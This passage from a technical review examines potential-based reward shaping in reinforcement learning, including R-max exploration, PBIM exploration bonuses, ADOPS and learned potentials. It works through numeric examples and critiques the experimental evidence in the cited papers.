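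They tested on RockSample, a standard grid task in which an agent checks rocks of unknown quality. Sampling a good rock gives 10, sampling a bad one gives −10 and leaving the grid gives 10. A planner with a short horizon tends to leave at once, since the exit reward is guaranteed and the rocks lie too far ahead.

Eck and colleagues compared three potentials with unshaped planning. One rewarded certainty about the rocks, one rewarded being close to a rock of uncertain quality, and one prioritized becoming certain about all the rocks before leaving. All three increased the total task reward at the shortest horizons, and none was ever significantly worse than no shaping. The third helped by far the most because it countered the early exit.

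They also stated that a planner optimising the shaped reward still optimises the original one. This cannot be true at a short horizon, where the improvement came from choosing different actions. Their 2016 theorem is stated more carefully, since it covers only the limit of an infinite horizon.

If every leaf score is within ε of the true value V\*, then by a standard error bound, an exact search to depth d estimates each action's value to within γ^d ε. Suppose γ = 0.9 and true values lie between 0 and 10. At depth 3, using a potential within 2 of the true value as the leaf score limits the error to 1.46, while scoring every leaf as zero allows an error of up to 7.29. At depth 50 the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.05, so the quality of the potential matters little.

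*Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) uses potentials in a similar role for an agent that plans over its uncertainty about the environment itself. Exact planning is generally intractable in this setting too.

### Unknown states in R-max

The R-max algorithm learns a model of the task and plans with it. As Grześ and Kudenko (2009) explain in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, it starts by treating any untried action as leading to the highest possible return, V_max, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar parts of the task. After the agent has tried an action in a state m times, the algorithm replaces this estimate with the observed average outcomes and plans again.

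A planned path therefore stops at the first unknown state, even if the task itself never ends. With shaping, a path that reaches an unknown state s_N after N steps has a return of

rewards along the way + γ^N [V_max + Φ(s_N)] − Φ(s_0).

The potentials of known states cancel, so shaping can guide R-max's exploration only through the potentials of unknown states. If the designer sets those to zero, R-max explores exactly as it would without shaping.

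Suppose γ = 0.9, V_max = 10, and two unknown states A and B are two and four steps away, with no reward on the way. Without shaping, their discounted values are 8.1 and 6.56, so the agent tries A first. If B has a potential of 3 and A has a potential of 0, B's discounted value rises to 0.6561 × 13 = 8.53, and the agent tries B first.

R-max is guaranteed to make only a limited number of poor decisions as long as it stays optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates the value of an unknown state. To ensure this, Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, required the potential to be at least V\* in every state. Grześ argues that the potential only has to be non-negative in unknown states and zero in known terminal states, and can take any value elsewhere. He traces the stricter requirement to a V_max term that Asmuth and colleagues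 added by mistake.

Grześ's condition is much easier to meet, since it needs only a rough ranking of the unknown states. However, it is sufficient but not necessary for optimism. An unknown state counts for V_max + Φ(s), and optimism requires only that this sum be at least V\*(s). A designer who knows that A is worth at most 4 could give it a potential of −6. A would then count for 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, and the agent might never need to visit it.

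A non-negative potential can make the agent explore a promising state sooner, but it cannot produce this saving, because it never lowers an unknown state's value below the one ordinary R-max assigns. The stricter requirement is also the right one for a program that uses Φ(s) in place of V_max, because the potential is then the unknown state's entire value.

In R-max, the bias disappears as the agent learns. Once a state is known, planned paths continue through it, so its potential cancels. When the agent no longer has a reason to visit unknown states, no end-state term affects its choice.

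### Guidance for episodes that miss the goal

Ordinary learners have no such mechanism, so keeping the term is harder to justify. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue for keeping it in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. If the only reward is for reaching the goal and the last potential is always zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s_0), whether the agent almost reached the goal or stayed at the start.

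In the three-step corridor episodes, for example, always going right has a shaped return of about 0.82 and always going left about 0.27, but under the rule both returns become 1. The individual shaping rewards still favour going right, but the last one cancels the advantage. Cipollone and colleagues accept a biased task so that the guidance lasts.

They remove the bias from the final policy with two learners:

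1. The program solves a simplified version of the task, such as a map with one state per room, and uses its optimal values as potentials.
2. In the detailed task, a biased learner trains on the shaped rewards, with the last potential kept. It chooses all the actions, some of them at random.
3. A second learner trains on the same steps but receives only the task reward.
4. At the end, the program returns the second learner's policy. If there is a still more detailed version of the task, the value of this policy becomes the potential there.

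In Grześ's two-goal example at γ = 0.99, the biased learner would settle on g1, the wrong goal. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it still reaches g2 in about 5% of episodes. The second learner learns from these episodes that g2 is worth 100 and g1 is worth 0, so its policy is correct.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner converges to the optimal policy however bad the potential is. The proof requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which excludes PPO, and a biased learner that keeps trying every action in every state. It does not limit how long convergence takes. If the biased learner prefers the wrong one of two actions in each of five successive states and, as before, chooses at random 10% of the time, it takes all five correct actions only about once in three million attempts.

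### The 8-rooms comparison

Cipollone and colleagues compared the two forms of shaping in the grid of eight rooms that Canonaco and colleagues later reused. Both used the same potentials, and Q-learning did noticeably better with the form that kept the last potential. Early in training, only this form gave different returns to failed episodes that ended at different estimated distances from the goal. In a separate comparison on the same grid, Q-learning without shaping did not converge in a reasonable time.

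Under the paper's definitions, goals have a potential of zero in both versions, so the two can differ only when an episode runs out of time. Setting the potential to zero then penalises the agent most when it is in the most promising rooms. The time limit seems only to restart the agent, so the standard treatment would be to keep the potential and bootstrap from the last state. That removes the bias without a second learner, but the comparison did not include it.

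The experiment is therefore good evidence against setting the potential to zero at every timeout, but weaker evidence that an agent needs a biased objective to learn quickly.

Another test used simplified maps with doors that do not exist in the detailed grid. The first map had one false door, which led directly to the goal, and the second added another between two rooms. Learning slowed as the errors grew, but Q-learning still found the desired policy, and the wrong maps were still more useful than no map.

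The second learner needs extra computation but no extra environment steps. Canonaco and colleagues consider it unnecessary in goal tasks, where they argue that the bias is often absent.

### Keeping only the destination

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, weaken the guarantee. Their shaping may change the optimal policy, but an agent that is optimal for the new rewards must still end up inside the set of states where an agent that is optimal for the original rewards ends up. They define this set as the smallest one in which the original optimal agent is certain to be after some finite time.

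In the basic version, each step that ends in the goal area gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives at most Δ, which is below 1. The extra rewards do not have to cancel. An agent that stops at the best place outside the goal collects at most Δ/(1 − γ) in total. One that reaches the goal area on step t and stays there collects at least γ^(t−1)/(1 − γ), if the rewards on the way are not negative. Going to the goal is therefore better if

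γ > Δ^(1/(t−1)).

For Δ = 0.5 and a goal 100 steps away, γ has to be above 0.993.

This argument depends on the agent collecting the goal reward on every step after it arrives. If the episode ended on arrival, the agent would receive 1 only once, whereas waiting at a reward of 0.5 per step would be worth up to 5 at γ = 0.9. A designer who uses the method in a task with a terminal goal can therefore teach the agent to stop just short of the goal.

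Schubert and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table. They made the plan with a noise-free model, so the robot could not follow it exactly. The extra reward rose as the robot advanced along the plan or came closer to it. For comparison, they used potential-based shaping with a potential of the same shape but 50 times as large, because that scale worked well for it.

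Some of the 40 agents trained with relaxed shaping succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. None of the 40 trained with potential-based shaping, or of the 40 trained without shaping, did so within 1,500. Relaxed shaping also did better in other pushing tasks, in pick-and-place tasks and with PPO.

But the discount factor was 0.9. With rewards of up to 0.5 outside the goal, the worst-case formula covers only goals within seven steps, and the robot needs at least ten steps to move one unit on a table three units wide. Schubert and colleagues show that the requirement on γ no longer applies if the agent can follow a steadily rising reward all the way to the goal. The experiments rely on a condition close to this one, so they support the method when the plan is roughly right, but a plan that is wrong overall could mislead the agent.

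*Learning to Execute* (2021) extends the method to several plans at once. It caps the extra reward at half the goal reward, gives no extra reward at the goal, and requires a sufficiently high discount factor.

### Returning the potential on the last step

*EvIL* (2024), a paper on learning from demonstrations, instead removes the bias completely. The shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step but the last. On the last step, it is the potential of the episode's first state minus that of its last state. The shaping rewards add up to zero, so the return is the same as without shaping.

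This works only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, an agent that gains 1 in potential on the first step and loses it on step 100 still has a net discounted gain of 0.63. With this method, an episode that fails near the goal also goes back to scoring the same as one that fails far away, which is the drawback that led Cipollone and colleagues to keep the term.

### Deploying the biased policy

A planner with leaf scores has only one policy, and the scores influence every action it takes, so a bad potential harms whoever relies on the planner. The designer can reduce the harm by searching deeper or improving the scores, but has no separate unbiased policy to switch to.

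With two learners, keeping the end-state term mainly reduces the reward earned during training. In the two-goal example, the agent earns an average task reward of 5 per episode during training, compared with 95 if it favoured g2, but the deployed policy then earns 100. The low reward during training matters little in a simulation but could matter a lot on a real robot.

If the designer deploys the biased learner instead, its users get 0 in every episode. The designer would not see the mistake in the training log, because g1 has the higher shaped return. Testing on the task reward alone would reveal it.

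Cipollone and colleagues bound the loss from following the biased policy in the original task by

2n(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of states in the simplified map. The number ν measures how much the true values vary among the cells through which the agent can enter a room, and is zero if each pair of rooms shares a single doorway. The number ε is the largest difference between the biased and the optimal policy in the probability of leaving a room for a particular neighbour after a given number of steps.

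In a goal task the loss cannot exceed 1. With eight rooms, γ = 0.9 and ν = 0, the bound falls below 1 only if ε is less than about 0.0006, meaning the two policies must already move between rooms in almost the same way. The formula shows what makes a simplified map useful, but it gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to deploy the biased policy.

Relaxed shaping has no second learner either. Its guarantee covers where the robot ends up, but not how long it takes or what it passes through on the way. This may be acceptable for a box on an empty table. If the route matters, the designer has to include it in the task reward and check that the extra rewards do not outweigh it.

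## Exploration bonuses and learned potentials

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They usually don't come from a potential, so setting the last potential to zero is not enough to keep them from changing the optimal policy. One method subtracts all the bonuses on the last step, which can work in short episodes but fails in very long ones. Potentials learned during training have a simpler problem because a neural network won't necessarily output zero in a terminal state.

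### Bonuses that reward delay

A simple exploration bonus is α/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s in the current episode and α scales the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) suits larger tasks. It trains one network to copy the output of a fixed, random network and uses the copying error as the bonus. The error is largest in states unlike those the agent has seen.

Neither bonus guarantees policy invariance. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the same point about two newer bonuses, E3B and NovelD. NovelD rewards a rise in novelty but does not penalize a fall, so its bonuses do not cancel as potential-based ones would.

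*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* shows in its appendix when the count bonus makes standing still worthwhile. If the agent has been in its cell for n steps, waiting one more step adds a bonus of α/(n + 1) but delays a goal reward of 1, reducing its discounted value by about 1 − γ. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is at most 0.0025, less than the loss of 0.01. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the bonus is as high as 0.0125 and the loss is 0.005, so the agent gains by waiting until n reaches 4.

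### Turning a bonus into a potential

The paper's solution is potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. Write F_k for the bonus on the step out of s_k, and B_k for the discounted sum of all bonuses from that step to the end of the episode. Then

F_k = B_k − γB_{k+1}.

This is a shaping reward with the potential Φ_k = −B_k. B_k isn't known until the episode ends, but the program doesn't need it because F_k is already available.

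No bonuses follow the last step, so this potential is zero at the end, as the zero-terminal rule requires. Yet the bonus can still change the best policy. The rule is enough for an ordinary potential because Φ(s_k) is fixed before the agent acts in s_k, whereas B_k depends on what the agent does next. PBIM therefore uses a broader boundary condition: on every step k, the expected value of

γ^(N−k) Φ_N − Φ_k

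must not depend on the action the agent takes on that step. With Φ_N = 0 this expression equals B_k, which fails the condition. PBIM instead sets Φ_N to −B_0/γ^N, which makes the expression zero at the start of the episode. The agent then receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when it receives

−(F_0/γ^(N−1) + F_1/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

in place of the last bonus.

Suppose an agent in the corridor gets a bonus of 0.5 for each new cell and walks from cell 1 to G in four steps, with γ = 0.9. The last column shows a variant, discussed below, that takes each bonus back one step later.

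| Step | Discount | Original bonus | All repaid at the end | Repaid after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.056 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.056 |
| 4 to G | 0.729 | 0.5 | −1.859 | −0.556 |
| Discounted total | | 1.72 | 0 | 0 |

Each bonus is later deducted, scaled up to offset the discounting. The first bonus of 0.5 leads to a deduction of 0.5/0.729, or 0.69, three steps later. The bonuses therefore give the agent no reason to end the episode earlier or later. But the deductions all fall on the step into the goal, where they turn the task reward of 1 into a total of −0.86.

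The proof that PBIM preserves the optimal policies assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. This holds for counts and RND, but not for empowerment bonuses, which measure how much the agent could still influence its surroundings. The episode also has to end, because PBIM subtracts the accumulated bonuses only at that point.

PBIM's return stops at step N however the episode ends, which fits a time-limited task. If the learner bootstrapped at a time limit after PBIM had subtracted the accumulated intrinsic reward, its value estimate for the last state would already include an expected subtraction, so the learner would count the subtraction twice.

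### Subtracting the average

If bonuses are always positive, the agent gets a bonus at every step but the last, where a large penalty cancels the earlier bonuses. It may then learn to avoid the states where episodes end, which in a goal task include the goal. The paper's normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before adding them up to get the penalty. In the corridor, where every bonus is 0.5, the penalty would be zero.

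*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* tests both versions in DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the time limit is 640 steps. The agents had a memory and trained with PPO for 10 million steps, using the count bonus.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a longer paper from the same group, adds variants that take back each bonus after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With D = 1, this is ordinary shaping with a potential of F_{k−1}/γ that is set to zero at the end of the episode. The table combines results from both papers. "Weak" means α = 0.005 with γ = 0.99, and "strong" means α = 0.025 with γ = 0.995. Learning times are in millions of steps.

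| Treatment of the bonus | Learning time, weak | Final episode length, weak | Learning time, strong | Final episode length, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Unchanged | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |

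With the strong bonus, the agent learned quickly when the average was subtracted and failed otherwise. Even with the subtraction, it took 51 steps per episode when 38 were enough. The guarantee covers which policy is best, not which policy PPO finds in 10 million steps. Repaying after 10 steps gave much shorter episodes, with or without subtracting the average.

The figures apparently come from one training run per setting, with the spread measured across 16 parallel copies of the environment. The significance tests therefore do not measure how much the results would vary between random seeds.

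The second test was Cliff Walking, a small grid where the reward is −100 for falling off a cliff, 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Tabular Q-learners received a large RND bonus that they did not need. Over 10 runs in the first paper, agents with the plain bonus or its unnormalised potential-based version failed to reach the goal, while agents with the normalised version did as well as those with no bonus.

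The longer paper repeated the test with more episodes and a faster reduction in random actions. The plain RND agents now also learned to reach the goal, though slowly. In the final tests, only agents without a bonus and those that repaid the bonus after one step consistently took the shortest route of 13 steps. With normalised PBIM, the most common action in each cell was correct, but not every run followed the whole route. The results on both tasks suggest that repaying the bonus earlier leads to better final behaviour.

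### Repayment in a 4,500-step game

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that their earlier method breaks down in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Episodes can last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99, so a bonus from the first step of the longest episode grows by a factor of about 10^19 before the method subtracts it from the agent's reward. In DoorKey, the largest possible factor was about 620, and only about 25 with the strong bonus.

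An ordinary potential does not cause this problem, because the shaping reward at each step subtracts the potential of the state the agent is leaving. PBIM instead subtracts the whole episode's bonuses at the end, scaling each one up to offset the discounting since the agent received it.

Forbes and colleagues observed final penalties of about the predicted size. Almost immediately, the policy put all its probability on standing still, so the agent stopped exploring and never scored a point, whether or not they subtracted the average. They ran each version only once, but the failure is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

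Taking back each bonus sooner avoids the huge final penalty, and a delay of one step (D = 1) worked best in a search over delays. But over 10 runs each, both versions with D = 1 scored significantly lower than plain RND (p = 0.009 with the average subtracted and p = 0.031 without). The final penalty therefore explains PBIM's failure but not these lower scores. They are probably lower because neighbouring states have similar bonuses, so taking a bonus back after one step cancels most of the signal.

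### Correcting a bonus on the spot

The new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), does not subtract the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode. It uses two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonuses, and changes a bonus only if the bonus would reverse a judgement based on the task reward.

Suppose that under the current policy the agent expects 1.0 in task reward and 0.5 in bonuses from its present state. One action would lower the expected task reward to 0.8 but earn a bonus of 0.6 now and later bonuses with a discounted value of 0.4. Its total of 1.8 is higher than the policy's 1.5, although the action is worse for the task. ADOPS cuts the action's bonus by slightly more than 0.3, so the total falls just below 1.5. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current policy but has a lower total, ADOPS raises its bonus until the totals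 are equal. ADOPS leaves all other bonuses unchanged.

The agent can therefore keep some bonuses permanently, and their total may depend on its actions. If the shaping rewards were chosen without knowledge of the task rewards, this would break a guarantee, but ADOPS adjusts its bonuses to the task rewards as the agent learns them. ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and if they do, it needs only the usual rule that a terminal state has a value of zero.

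However, ADOPS depends on the accuracy of its critics. The main proof assumes that the values for the current policy are exact and that the learner never settles on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. Because critics are inaccurate early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a version called ADOPES, which starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction.

They compared three versions of ADOPS with plain RND over 20 runs each and report the scores as learning curves. All three finished above RND on average, but the paper reports a significant advantage only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). Because they tested several versions, this is modest evidence of an improvement over RND. ADOPS has a much clearer advantage over older methods that preserve the optimal policy. One of these, PIES, reduces the bonus to zero by the middle of training. It did well at first, but its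 score dropped as the bonus disappeared, and all three versions of ADOPS beat it (p < 0.0001 for each).

### The agent's own values as a potential

The optimal value function is an attractive potential, but the agent does not know it in advance. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead:

Φ(s) = η · max Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over actions and the constant η sets the strength. The potential changes as the agent learns. If η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), they prove that it converges to ηV\*/(1 + η), where V\* is the optimal value without shaping. (The theorem as printed omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.)

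A terminal state has a value of zero, so this potential meets the zero-terminal rule if the program uses that zero in both the learning target and the shaping reward. But the network also outputs a number for terminal states, and training never corrects it. Adamczyk and colleagues add the shaping reward before the learner computes its target. The usual factor of (1 − terminated) then removes the next state's value from the target, but not the potential already in the reward. Their theory covers only endless tasks, and the paper gives no separate rule for terminal states or time limits.

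The difference could be large in their Atari experiments, where losing a life counts as a termination. Suppose η = 2, γ = 0.99 and the network's value estimate is 3 both before and after the agent loses a life, with no reward on that step. The target is −6 if the terminal potential is zero, but 0.99 × 6 − 6 = −0.06 if the potential is computed from the network's output, which removes almost all of the penalty for losing the life. Multiplying the next state's potential, as well as its value, by (1 − terminated) would restore the target to −6.

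Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting and 10 million steps per run. With the best nonzero η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. Choosing η on the same runs used for scoring somewhat inflates these figures. The best single setting was η ≈ 2, about 400 times the largest value the proof allows at γ = 0.99. Shaping also helped in Pendulum, a control task with no terminal state. None of the experiments varied the potential at the end of an episode, so they do not show whether that potential affected the scores.

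### Potentials from a vision-language model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, by Müller and Kudenko, imposes the zero explicitly. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compares pairs of images from the agent's experience and picks the one closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." A second network learns a score for each image from these choices. The potential is

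- 0 in a terminal state, and
- 0.9 times the score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, in any other state.

The cap of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so that even the agent's first success looks worthwhile in a task that ends at the goal.

In the experiments, however, a simulated robot arm received a reward of 1 on every step that an object was in its target position, and episodes ended only at a time limit of 500 steps in one set of tasks and 280 in the other. The terminal rule therefore matters only if the program treats the time limit as terminal. The paper does not specify whether it does, and its pseudocode computes the next state's potential without checking whether the episode has ended.

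The choice probably made little difference. At γ = 0.99, keeping the potential adds at most 0.006 to the return after 500 steps and 0.054 after 280. By comparison, an arm that reaches the target position by step 50 and stays there has a return of more than 50. A drift in the overall level of the learned potential would matter just as little. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that raising every nonterminal potential by c lowers the discounted shaping total by c if the episode terminates, but by only c(1 − γ^T) if it stops at a limit of T steps. For c = 0.5 and T = 280, these two reductions differ by 0.03.

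Over five runs per task, the learned potential sped up learning compared with the goal reward alone, though only slightly in two tasks where the model's choices were no better than chance. In a separate test with 20 runs, the agent still learned to open a door even when a program that always preferred the wrong image replaced the model. Adding the learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks. This is good evidence for using a learned score as a potential instead of a reward, but no experiment compares different potentials for the last state.
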